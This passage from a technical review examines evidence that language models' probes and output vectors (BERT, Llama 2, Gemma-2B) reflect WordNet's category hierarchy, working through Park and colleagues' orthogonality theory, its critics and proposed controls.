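The experiment's main limitation is that it includes no model that learned from anything besides text, so we can't tell whether the poor scores come from distributional learning, these particular models or the probe. The closest comparison is Qin and colleagues' study, in which additional training on pictures barely changed how well the unembedding vectors matched WordNet. Cao and colleagues have good evidence that relations such as hypernymy do not have a strong, simple form in the vectors they tested that carries over to new words, but showing that text cannot teach these relations would require quite different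 evidence.

### Fitting a map to WordNet's distances

A distance probe does not name relations. It tries to find a view of the vectors in which they are laid out like WordNet's tree. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the method in 2019 for the grammatical structure of sentences, and others have since applied it to hypernymy. The researcher looks for a matrix B, the same for all words, such that for the vectors h_i and h_j of any two words

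|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of links between the two words in WordNet

Training adjusts B to make the average gap between the two sides as small as possible. A depth probe works in the same way with single words:

|B h_i|² ≈ number of links from the word up to the top

The distance is squared because squared distances can exactly match the number of links between concepts in any tree. An exact fit places the top concept at zero and makes every link a step of length 1, at right angles to all the other steps. The path from dog to cat has four links, so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while the ordinary distance is 2. This construction needs a separate dimension for every link, so a map with a few hundred dimensions can only approximate a hierarchy as large as WordNet's.

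Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied both probes to BERT. They took sentences from a collection of web text, looked up the nouns and verbs in WordNet, and trained the probes on each of the model's 24 layers. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers and is 1 when the orders are identical. In the best layers, the correlation was 0.89 for depth and 0.82 for distance. When they fitted the probes to randomly generated trees instead, the correlation was at most about 0.24, even on the training data.

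They also split the map into a rotation and a separate scaling of each dimension. During training, most of the scaling factors shrank to zero, which showed how many dimensions the probe needed. It used 19 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions for depth and 263 for distance, though Cao and colleagues' summary gives roughly twenty for both. When the researchers trained probes for grammar and for WordNet together on layer 16, the two kinds of probe used entirely separate dimensions.

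These correlations are impressive, but there are several reasons to think they overstate how well BERT's geometry matches WordNet. Cao and colleagues point out that the two words in each pair came from the same sentence. BERT's vector for a word also reflects the words around it, so each vector may contain information about the other word that it would lack if the words came from different texts.

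Limisiewicz and Mareček also don't report keeping test words out of the training data. "Dog" has the same depth in every sentence, so a probe could memorise that depth in training and reuse it on the test set. The description suggests that each sentence had its own random tree. If so, the random trees don't rule out memorisation, because a word's position in them changed from sentence to sentence and the probe had no fixed position to memorise. A stricter control would give each word one random position in the hierarchy and use it in every sentence.

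Mixing nouns with verbs makes depth even easier to predict. WordNet's verb hierarchy is much shallower than its noun hierarchy, so a probe that only told nouns from verbs would get much of the depth ordering right. This may explain why the probe needed so few dimensions.

### A test on nouns alone

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems. They used only nouns, because a probe might otherwise succeed by recognising parts of speech, and they gave the models single terms instead of sentences. Their dataset of 35,352 sets of words covers most of WordNet's noun synsets. They fitted a map to 200 dimensions and calculated the correlation between the distances after mapping and WordNet's path lengths.

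The best correlation was 0.41 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 0.29 for Pythia with 1.4 billion. Scores rose with size among the Pythia models but levelled off at 7 billion parameters among the Llama models. They were highest in the middle layers, which supports the doubt about Cao and colleagues' use of the final layer. Limisiewicz and Mareček also got their best WordNet results before the final layer, at around the sixth to eighth of 24 layers.

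The models differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.82 and 0.41 to the stricter test. But Llama 2 is much larger and newer than BERT, so it probably wouldn't do worse on the same task.

A test on speech shows that a model can reach such a score without representing meaning. Orhan and colleagues converted the words to synthetic speech and probed models trained on audio. A model trained on English speech reached a correlation of about 0.1, but models trained on music, environmental sounds or French speech scored in the same range. Most of the speech models' score therefore came from how the words sound, probably because related concepts often have similar names. For example, "hunting dog" contains the sound of "dog", and the two are close together in WordNet.

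Text models can use the same clue, since the written form of "hunting dog" also contains "dog". Removing pairs that share a word would show how much of the 0.41 depends on this clue.

Orhan and colleagues recognise that path length may be part of the problem. They argue that there is little reason for a model to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as the one between "dog" and "cat". But most pairs of nouns are more like "dog" and "river", with paths that meet only near the top of WordNet, where the divisions are most arbitrary. If two nouns meet only at "entity", the length of the path between them is the sum of their depths, so a map could do well on these pairs by capturing how specific each word is, without placing it in the right branch.

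They therefore trained a second probe to recover which concepts are linked, ignoring the exact distances. It recovered the links better than the distance probe did, which suggests that the models' vectors preserve WordNet's neighbourhoods better than its path lengths.

This second probe takes its training objective from Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela, who used it in 2017 to produce Poincaré embeddings. These are vectors in a curved space that has more room towards its edge, much as a tree has more branches further from its root. Nickel and Kiela trained the vectors on WordNet's own links, so the close match with WordNet shows that the space suits hierarchies. It isn't evidence that a language model, which learns only from text, arranges its vectors the same way.

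## How are WordNet's categories arranged in a language model's output vectors?

In the output vectors of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, the vector for a category such as "mammal" is roughly the vector for its parent category, "animal", plus a vector perpendicular to the parent's. Park and colleagues predicted this arrangement from the way a model turns its output vectors into probabilities, then tested it on hundreds of WordNet categories. Their theory specifies the angles in advance, unlike a distance probe, which learns whichever map fits WordNet best.

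### What should an "animal" vector do?

The theory extends earlier work on concepts that can be defined by pairs of words. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) studied pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", which differ mainly in gender. If a model has a direction for gender, subtracting one word's vector from the other's should give a vector along that direction for every pair. The concept "is an animal" can't be defined this way because no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog".

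Park and colleagues define a concept as a set of tokens. The set for animal includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and mammal is below animal because every token in the mammal set is also in the animal set. They define a concept's vector by how it changes the model's output when added to the final hidden state h. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of mammal and bird words, because otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". It should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged, such as whether the next word is English or French.

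These requirements determine a good deal about the vector. Write v(y) for the output vector of token y, in coordinates still to be chosen. Comparing two tokens cancels the sum in the model's probability formula and leaves

log [P(tiger) / P(dog)] = h · (v(tiger) − v(dog))

Adding the concept vector c_animal to h changes this quantity by c_animal · (v(tiger) − v(dog)). Since both words are animals, the change must be zero, so "tiger" and "dog" must have the same dot product with c_animal. The same argument applies to any two animals and to any two words that are not animals. In their conference talk, Park and colleagues illustrated this with a line along the animal direction, with "flower" and "car" at one point and "tiger" and "dog" at another.

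Subtracting the same vector from every token's vector leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers can place the non-animals at zero. They then choose the length of the concept vector so that

c_animal · v(y) = |c_animal|² if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not

Before this step, "animal" had only a direction. Now it has a length too, which makes it possible to add and subtract concept vectors.

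The condition allows no degrees of membership, so a penguin has to score exactly as high on "bird" as a robin does. Each vector in Gemma-2B has only 2,048 entries, far fewer than there are tokens, so a concept vector can hardly satisfy the condition for every token at once, and we can expect an approximate fit at best. The theory also assumes that such vectors exist, and only experiments can show whether a given model has them.

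### Angles depend on the coordinates

Whether two vectors are perpendicular can depend on the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular because their dot product is zero. Doubling the first entry of each gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between these is 0.6. If these were a model's output vectors, halving the first entry of every hidden state would cancel the change and leave all the model's predictions the same. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both versions. Park, Choe and Veitch concluded that there is no obvious reason for the angles between raw output vectors to mean anything.

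The researchers chose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because they both change the language. Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical, so the researchers assumed that independently variable concepts are also nearly unrelated statistically across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn token is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

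From this assumption they derived a family of possible inner products (ways of multiplying two vectors to get lengths and angles). The family leaves one number free for each dimension, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They took the simplest option, which they call the causal inner product:

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. An equivalent and more convenient method is whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction and removes the correlations between entries:

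v(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (g(y) − μ)

where g(y) is the raw unembedding vector and μ is the average over the vocabulary. Ordinary products between whitened vectors equal causal inner products between the raw ones. The hidden states undergo the opposite change, so the model's probabilities are unaffected.

The theory also relies on whitening to align two directions. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" measures how far a hidden state favours the female word. To make the model favour that word more, a researcher has to add a vector to the hidden state, and in raw coordinates the right vector may point in quite a different direction from that difference. Under the researchers' assumptions, the two directions are the same after whitening.

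In a test on LLaMA-2, adding the gender vector to the hidden state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same addition made "woman" the most likely next word, with "queen" second.

They also measured the angles between the directions for 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes such as singular to plural, along with several pairs of languages. Most of the directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and most of the exceptions made sense. For example, the direction for capital letters overlapped with some of the language directions, perhaps because German, unlike English, capitalises all its nouns.

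### Why the step to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal"

The main prediction about hierarchy is

c_animal · (c_mammal − c_animal) = 0

In the simplest case, all mammals share one output vector, all other animals share a second, and all remaining tokens share a third. "Dog" and "parrot" are both animals, so their vectors have the same inner product with c_animal, which makes c_animal perpendicular to v(dog) − v(parrot). Adding c_mammal − c_animal to the hidden state moves the model from other animals to mammals, making "dog" more likely relative to "parrot" without changing the relative probabilities within either group. In the whitened space, the vector that changes the contrast between two groups has the same direction as the difference between their output vectors. So c_mammal − c_animal has the same direction as v(dog) − v(parrot) and must also be perpendicular to c_animal.

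For instance, let "dog" be (2, 1), "parrot" (2, −4) and "car" (0, 0). Then the animal vector, c_animal, is (2, 0), and its dot product is 4 with both animals and 0 with the car. The mammal vector is (2, 1), and its dot product is 5 with the dog and 0 with the other two. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to the animal vector.

Equal products alone would not guarantee a right angle. If "dog" were (2, 4) and "parrot" were (2, −6), the vectors (2, 0) for animal and (3, 1) for mammal would still meet the condition on products. But the step between them would be (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 0). The prediction of a right angle therefore depends on the assumption about whitening.

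Park and colleagues derive three more right angles in a similar way:

- The animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between mammal and bird.
- The difference between plant and animal is perpendicular to the difference between mammal and bird.
- Successive steps down the hierarchy are perpendicular, such as the one from animal to mammal and the one from mammal to carnivore.

By Pythagoras's theorem, squared lengths then add up along a path:

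|c_carnivore|² = |c_animal|² + |c_mammal − c_animal|² + |c_carnivore − c_mammal|²

More specific concepts therefore have longer vectors. The arrangement resembles the exact tree that a distance probe tests for, in which every link is a step at right angles to all the others. In Park and colleagues' theory, however, the steps can have any length, and the steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird need not be perpendicular.

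### Why categories form polytopes

Some concepts are a choice between several values, such as mammal, bird or fish. Each value has its own vector, and Park and colleagues represent the whole concept by the shape with these vectors as its corners. Three values normally give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Such shapes are called polytopes, whatever their number of dimensions.

If the model can make "fish" more likely without changing the balance between "mammal" and "bird", the three vectors must form a triangle, because moving along a single line through all three could not have that effect. The direction that has this effect runs towards the fish corner, at right angles to the side between mammal and bird. The same argument works for more values and gives a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of corners. The triangle is also perpendicular to the animal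 vector, by the first of the additional right angles, so moving within it changes the kind of animal without making animals more or less likely overall.

To illustrate this, Park and colleagues plotted Gemma-2B's tokens in the space spanned by these vectors, using the word lists from GPT-4 instead of WordNet's less familiar categories. Mammals, birds and fish clustered around separate corners, but the researchers had calculated those corners from the same words, which weakens this evidence. The definition also allows a polytope for any set of values, including "dog", "sandwich" and "running", so having a polytope doesn't show that a category is natural.

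### Estimating a concept vector

The theory requires all members of a category to have about the same product with the category's vector. Park and colleagues tried estimating the animal vector by averaging the whitened vectors of all animal words, but the products of individual words with this average varied too much, both for the words they had averaged and for new ones.

They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis instead, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. It gives less weight to directions in which the members of a group differ from one another. Let m be the average of a category's whitened vectors and C their covariance matrix. The estimate is

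u = C⁻¹m / |C⁻¹m|

c = (u · m) u

The first line gives the direction and the second gives the length. Suppose the vectors for a category's words have an average of (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second, and no correlation between the entries. The standard deviation of their dot products with the average is about half the mean of those products. The method gives the direction (1, 100). Dot products with this direction depend almost entirely on the second entry, and their standard deviation is only about a tenth of their mean.

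C is difficult to estimate because vectors with 2,048 entries give it about 2.1 million distinct numbers, and the smallest categories have only 35 training words. Park and colleagues used a method by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, which pulls an unreliable estimate of a covariance matrix towards a simpler matrix.

With so many entries and so few words, it is easy to find a direction along which the training words have nearly equal products, whatever the words are. The estimator also sets the vector's length so that these products average exactly |c|², as the theory requires. Testing whether a category has a concept vector therefore takes words the estimator hasn't seen.

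### What they found for nouns and verbs

For each category, Park and colleagues estimated the concept vector from the training words and tested it on held-out words and random words. They divided each word's product by |c|², so the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. In Gemma-2B, they report values close to 1 for held-out words and close to 0 for random words. This is good evidence that a category's words share a direction that also applies to other tokens in the category. Because of lexical leakage, it is weaker evidence about entirely new words.

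The researchers then compared the concept vectors. The vectors for mammal and bird both contain the animal vector, so they should be similar, while vectors for concepts with no close common ancestor should be much less similar. A grid of the cosines between all pairs of noun categories showed the same pattern as a grid of their distances in WordNet. The similarity between siblings is more informative than the similarity between a parent and child, which share many of their words and so would have similar vectors even if those words had nothing else in common.

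The study compares the grids by eye and reports no overall correlation. Qin and colleagues used a method from this study to compare other models' output vectors with WordNet and found correlations of around 0.4. The large branches of the hierarchy can be clearly visible in such a grid even when many individual distances don't match.

The central test measured the angle between a parent's vector and the vector from the parent to its child. In Gemma-2B, the cosine of this angle was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as predicted, and so was the cosine between successive parent-to-child vectors. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results for nouns. Park and colleagues compared these cosines with those from shuffled vectors and random parents, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they should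 not.

The verb results for Gemma-2B were much the same. Most verb categories had a usable concept vector, similar categories had similar vectors, and the cosines between parents and steps were near zero. This is a little surprising, because WordNet's verb hierarchy contains many wrong links. The categories with at least 50 words may have fewer wrong links than the rest, or the test may not be very sensitive to whether the links are right.

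### What happens without whitening

When Park and colleagues repeated the noun test on Gemma-2B after centring the vectors but not whitening them, the cosines between parents and steps were no longer close to zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a related failure, in which a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened output vectors found no meaningful features.

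Whitening may matter less in some models than in others. Park, Choe and Veitch found that in LLaMA-2, most independent concepts were already close to perpendicular in the raw coordinates, though whitening still improved the result. They suggest that training may have left LLaMA-2's output vectors with roughly equal variance in every direction, in which case whitening would change little. In Gemma-2B, the raw angles did not reflect meaning, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

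Nava and Wyart report that their conclusions about Gemma-2B's output vectors hold with or without whitening, so even in that model some signs of hierarchy don't depend on it. Park and colleagues' narrower claim about right angles does depend on whitening.

### Moving the output from plants to animals

Park and colleagues also tested whether a concept vector changes the intended contrasts and no others. They took the difference between two concept vectors, such as animal minus plant, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the hidden state. They then calculated how much the log of the probability ratio changed for every pair of words on opposite sides of a contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over these pairs.

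| Vector added | Change in the same contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change in the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 makes a typical animal word about 170 times as likely relative to a plant word as it was before. The balance between mammals and reptiles barely moves on average, but the theory requires no change for any pair, and the standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4. The animal vector therefore makes some reptiles noticeably more likely relative to some mammals, and others less likely. The researchers used all the words to estimate these vectors, so the table isn't a test on new words.

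These changes don't come from running the model on sentences. If the added vector is c, the log ratio for two tokens changes from h · (v(y₁) − v(y₀)) to (h + c) · (v(y₁) − v(y₀)), so the difference is

c · (v(y₁) − v(y₀))

The change does not depend on the hidden state h, so it is the same in every context and can be calculated from the output vectors without giving the model any text. The table therefore shows how the last step of the computation would respond to such a push. It does not show whether earlier layers ever produce one, or whether they use the category "animal" to reach their predictions.

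The ratio between two words' probabilities can also stay constant while the probabilities themselves change a lot. For example, "dog" and "lizard" could rise from 2% and 1% to 60% and 30%, leaving only 10% for all other words. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the earlier studies, which share three authors with the new one. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with a vector meant to turn verbs into their third-person form, such as "maintain" into "maintains". Simply adding the vector eventually worked, but along the way a lot of probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

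Park, Nief and colleagues address this by moving in small steps and recalculating the covariance matrix at each one, weighting every token by its current probability. Whitening uses a single covariance matrix that weights all tokens equally, however unlikely they are in the given sentence. The new method kept unrelated probabilities more stable, although simple addition also did well for some concepts. They conclude that a flat geometry, in which distances and angles are measured the same way everywhere, can't fully capture how a model represents meaning. The right angles found with WordNet may still describe the output vectors as a set fairly well, but they don't guarantee that adding a concept vector will change only the intended concept in a given sentence.

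### One layer and single tokens

Park and colleagues studied only the final layer. Their derivation depends on the formula that turns hidden states and output vectors into probabilities, and they estimate the whitening from the output vectors. Hidden states in earlier layers go through further computation before reaching this formula, so the same whitening may not give meaningful angles there. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the inner layers as an important open question.

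The method also needs words that are single tokens. This excludes words like "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". A single token can also represent both a whole word and the start of others. Park, Choe and Veitch give the example of "bas", which is a French word and also the beginning of "basalt" and "basil", so all three share its vector. Using only tokens that start with a space doesn't solve this problem.

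Two later studies looked for the same right angles outside these limits, with different results. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined parent and child concepts from WordNet in image and language models, representing each concept by the average vector of its members. At every layer, the cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero. The steps to two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30, so they pointed partly away from each other.

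As with Nguyen and colleagues' CLIP vectors, averaging could explain much of this. If a parent is the average of its children, the steps from the parent to its children must add up to zero. With n children and steps of equal length, the average cosine between these steps is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four children. A parent's average may not be made up exactly of its children's averages, but the more they overlap, the less we can learn about the models from these figures.

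Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the inner layers of several language models, using mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "metric space". Because most of the concepts' names have more than one token, he represented each concept by the model's hidden states at the end of short texts about it. He did not find the right angles. The vectors reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy of definitions, but not which one includes the other. Word statistics from the texts reflected closeness just as well.

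This doesn't contradict the results for output vectors, since the layers, concepts and data are all different. The difference in data may be particularly important, because with WordNet's lists a parent's vector comes partly from the same words as its child's, whereas Gangloff's concepts each had their own set of texts.

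## Would meaningless categories give the same arrangement?

Meaningless categories reproduce part of the arrangement. If a researcher fills a "parent" category with random words and puts some of the same words in a "child" category, the child's vector is roughly the parent's vector plus a perpendicular step, as Park and colleagues found for animal and mammal. But random categories with the same parent don't have similar vectors, and a random category's vector doesn't fit members of the category that were left out of the estimate. Testing for these two properties is therefore a better way to check whether a model's output vectors reflect WordNet's categories than testing for the perpendicular step.

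### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Two posts on the forum LessWrong raised this objection in 2024. The first, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of categories. One set grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five categories, each with about a hundred words that ChatGPT had picked to be unrelated. One of these categories began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, with the same right angles and polytopes.

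In the second post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha and four colleagues also replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still gave the same picture. A picture that appears without any training can't be evidence of what the model learned from text.

The emotions were a poor choice for this test. Joy and sadness really are kinds of emotion, so Park and colleagues' theory predicts the same arrangement for them as for mammals and birds. According to the first post, joy and sadness are opposites and should point in opposite directions, but the plot showed them as perpendicular. Kiho Park replied that the plot's axes came from sadness and from all emotions together, so it contained no information about the vector for joy. When Park estimated that vector from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22.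 The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so neither pair was perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* later reworded the point, arguing that individual joy words should have negative values along the sadness direction, not values around zero. But the theory requires a value of zero along a category's direction for every word outside that category, whether the word is "bliss" or "car". The paper also objects that such a direction can't steer a model both ways. That is a fair objection to the sadness vector alone, but in the theory, steering from sadness to joy uses the difference between the sadness and joy vectors.

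The nonsense categories are a better test, but the plots show little about either kind of category, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the second post. The mammal words are among the words used to calculate the animal direction, so they score high on both the animal and mammal directions. The plot's second axis also appears to be what remains of the mammal vector after removing its overlap with the animal vector, which makes the axes perpendicular whatever the data. The commenter asked why anyone would expect the plot for nonsense categories to look different.

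The polytopes are uninformative for a similar reason, because the researchers calculated the corners from the plotted words. Random categories also form triangles, since three random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line. In the reply, Park described the polytopes as a natural result of giving concept vectors a length. On that reading, the polytopes are a way of describing categories, and only new words clustering around the right corners would be evidence about the model.

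### Nearly perpendicular vectors

The critics give two reasons for the results. The first is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. In a plane the standard deviation is 0.71, so all angles are common. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions it is about 0.02.

The other reason is whitening, which pushes token vectors apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and then any made-up hierarchy would fit. The critics imagine six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs". Token a is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors and each of those has length 1, then

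blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(The post writes the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' theory requires.)

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. If all the whitened vectors have the same length, whitening fixes the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs at about 0.02, the same as for random vectors. Related tokens can still be much closer than that. Every token could have a cosine of 0.5 with a hundred related tokens, and those pairs would account for only a fifth of the total of squared cosines. So whitening makes most pairs nearly perpendicular without requiring this of related tokens such as "dog" and "horse".

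None of this explains by itself the central right angle, which is between the parent vector and the step from parent to child. If the parent and child vectors were just perpendicular and equal in length, that angle would be 135 degrees (a cosine of −0.71). In the blegg example, the right angle also depends on token a being in both categories.

### How shared words produce a right angle

Take four words whose vectors a, b, c and d are perpendicular and have length 1, so that no two words have anything in common. The parent category contains all four words and the child contains a and b. Using averages as category vectors gives

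parent = (a + b + c + d)/4

child = (a + b)/2

child − parent = (a + b − c − d)/4

The dot product of the step and the parent is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/16 = 0. The squared lengths also add up as the theory predicts, with 1/4 for the parent and 1/4 for the step giving 1/2 for the child. So the finding that more specific concepts have longer vectors also appears with meaningless words. The cosine between parent and child is 0.71 because they share two words.

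Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors and categories of any size. In their example, the child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent category contains those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". They describe their own estimator as similar to a plain average, though it is not one.

The right angle disappears if the parent's estimate omits one of the child's words. Suppose the researcher estimates the parent from b, c and d only, and the child still from a and b:

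(child − parent) · parent = 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6

The parent now has length √(1/3) and the step has length √(1/2), so the cosine is −0.41. A researcher can therefore test for this effect by estimating parent and child from different samples of words. Meaningless categories should then no longer give a right angle, and any right angle that remains needs another explanation.

### The controls, one by one

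The version of the study that the critics examined had no such test. In the reply to them, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and said that a second version now included them. The published version compares the real vectors with shuffled ones. It also pairs each category with a randomly chosen parent. Finally, it repeats the angle measurement with a separate 70% sample of words for each synset. These are the results for nouns in Gemma-2B:

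| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words along their category's vector (theory: 1) | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Similarity of parent and child | High | Still visible |
| Similarity of siblings | Substantial | Close to 0 |
| Cosine of parent and step, all words | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Cosine of parent and step, separate 70% samples | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

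Shuffling keeps the word lists and the set of vectors but changes which word has which vector, so it shows what the method produces from high dimensions, whitening and shared words alone. By this standard, the right angle that appears when the estimate uses all words is not evidence of meaning, as the critics said, and neither is the similarity between parent and child. The results for held-out words and for siblings do depend on which word has which vector.

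The random parent is a much weaker control. Park and colleagues report that the cosine is then far from zero, and conclude that the original right angle is not merely a product of high dimensions. That conclusion is correct, but nonsense would pass the same test. If the child's vector c and the random parent's vector q are perpendicular, the cosine between q and the step c − q is

−|q| / √(|q|² + |c|²)

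If the two vectors have equal lengths, this cosine is −0.71, whatever the words mean. A researcher who compared the true parent with a random one in a nested set of nonsense words would find zero for the true parent and a large negative number for the random one, the same contrast as with WordNet. The random parent can also give a value near zero for reasons unrelated to meaning. An average of many unrelated vectors is short, so if the random parent has a hundred times as many words as the child, the cosine is only about −0.10. If the random parent happens to be one of the child's ancestors, the words they share make the cosine zero again.

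Separate sampling is the control that deals with shared words. Suppose the researcher samples a fraction f of each category's words, and the parent has r times as many words as the child. For averages of perpendicular vectors of equal length, the expected cosine is about

−(1 − f) / √(r + 1 − 2f)

With 70% samples and a parent three times as large as the child, this gives −0.19, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors. They note that −0.2 is a large cosine in so many dimensions, and its magnitude is about nine times what is typical for random directions. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero, so shared words can't fully explain them. The test is less powerful for large parents, because meaningless categories would give only −0.10 with a parent ten times as large as the child.

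### Plurals could restore the right angle

The separate samples consist of tokens, not whole words, so if "dog" is missing from the sample for animal, "dogs" or "Dog" is probably there, with a similar vector. The real vectors may therefore keep much of the overlap that separate sampling was supposed to remove. The shuffled vectors don't, because after shuffling "dog" and "dogs" no longer have similar vectors.

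To see how large the effect could be, take an extreme case in which every word has four forms with identical vectors, and different words have unrelated vectors. With 70% samples and a parent three times as large as the child, the expected cosine is about −0.07 instead of −0.19. Categories without any shared meaning would come much closer to a right angle than the shuffled control suggests. The actual effect should be smaller, because real words often have fewer than four forms in the vocabulary and the forms' vectors are only similar. But Park and colleagues' control can't separate this effect from the effect of meaning.

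### A sensible child under a nonsensical parent

Another difficulty would remain even if every word had only one form. Suppose that held-out animal words really do have the value the theory requires, so that each one's product with the animal vector p is |p|². Mammals are animals, so the average of the mammal words, m, has that product too, and

(m − p) · p = |p|² − |p|² = 0

If the mammal vector is close to this average, the right angle follows from the result for held-out words and adds little new evidence.

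The right angle also appears when the parent isn't a sensible category. Suppose a parent consists of mammals and vehicles in equal numbers, and the average vectors of the two groups, M and V, are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent's vector is (M + V)/2, the step to mammal is (M − V)/2, and their dot product is (1 − 1)/4 = 0. Separate sampling would barely change this, since any large sample of mammals has roughly the same average. We therefore can't use the right angle to distinguish "animal" from "mammal or vehicle".

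This may explain why WordNet's verbs passed the same test even though many of their links are wrong. A category whose verbs resemble one another can form a right angle with its parent even if that parent is the wrong one.

Sibling similarity does distinguish the two cases. Mammals and birds have similar vectors, while M and V in the example have a cosine of zero. Shared words are a smaller problem here, because siblings mostly contain different words and the shuffled control keeps any overlap. Plurals are a smaller problem too, because "dog" and "dogs" both belong to mammal and neither belongs to bird. The similarity also can't arise just because the words are English nouns, since unrelated noun categories are much less similar to each other. Of the results in the table, sibling similarity is the best evidence that the output vectors reflect the hierarchy above single categories.

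The objection also doesn't undermine the result for held-out words as evidence about individual categories. Lexical leakage may explain some of that result but probably not all, because He and colleagues lost little accuracy when they kept the spellings of a word together.

The two sides still disagree. Both presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still described the right angles and polytopes in its abstract as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". In their talk, Park and colleagues kept hierarchy as perpendicularity among their main results, and also compared the similarities between categories with those from shuffled vectors. The critics are right about the polytopes and about right angles estimated from all words, but their argument doesn't account for the similarity of siblings.

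### What a better control would look like

A researcher could remove the shared words completely by dividing the vocabulary in half, keeping all forms of a word together so that plurals don't restore the overlap. The researcher would then estimate animal from the words in one half and mammal from the mammals in the other. If the parent is three times as large as the child, meaningless categories should give a cosine of −0.5, which would be much easier to distinguish from zero than the −0.19 expected with 70% samples.

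Shuffling should also keep the forms of a word together, so that "dog" and "dogs" move as a unit but lose their connection to "horse". Exchanging vectors only between words of similar frequency would guard against another explanation, that the members of a category resemble each other because they are about equally common. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much the results vary by chance.

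To test the hierarchy, the researcher has to keep the lowest categories intact and assign them to random parents, so mammals might be grouped with vehicles and fruit. The new parents should be about as large as the old ones, because size affects the length of a vector and therefore the angles. If WordNet's hierarchy gives the same right angles as the random hierarchies, the angles reflect only the lowest categories. A clear difference in the angles or in the similarity of siblings would be evidence that the representations also reflect WordNet's higher levels.

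## Why does the hierarchy appear, and when in training?

Related words tend to occur near each other in text, and this may be enough to produce the hierarchy in a language model's output vectors. Nava and Wyart showed that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in WordNet, simple word vectors will separate broad categories more strongly than narrow ones. Gemma 2B's output vectors show much the same pattern. Broad categories appear early in training. He and colleagues could decode all 35 supersenses they tested in Pythia-160M within the first 1% of training.

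### Do related words occur together?

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns occur near each other in the English Wikipedia. They removed everything except WordNet nouns and counted pairs up to 16 remaining words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so the researchers compared each count with the one expected by chance. If R is the actual count divided by the expected one, their statistic is

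M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

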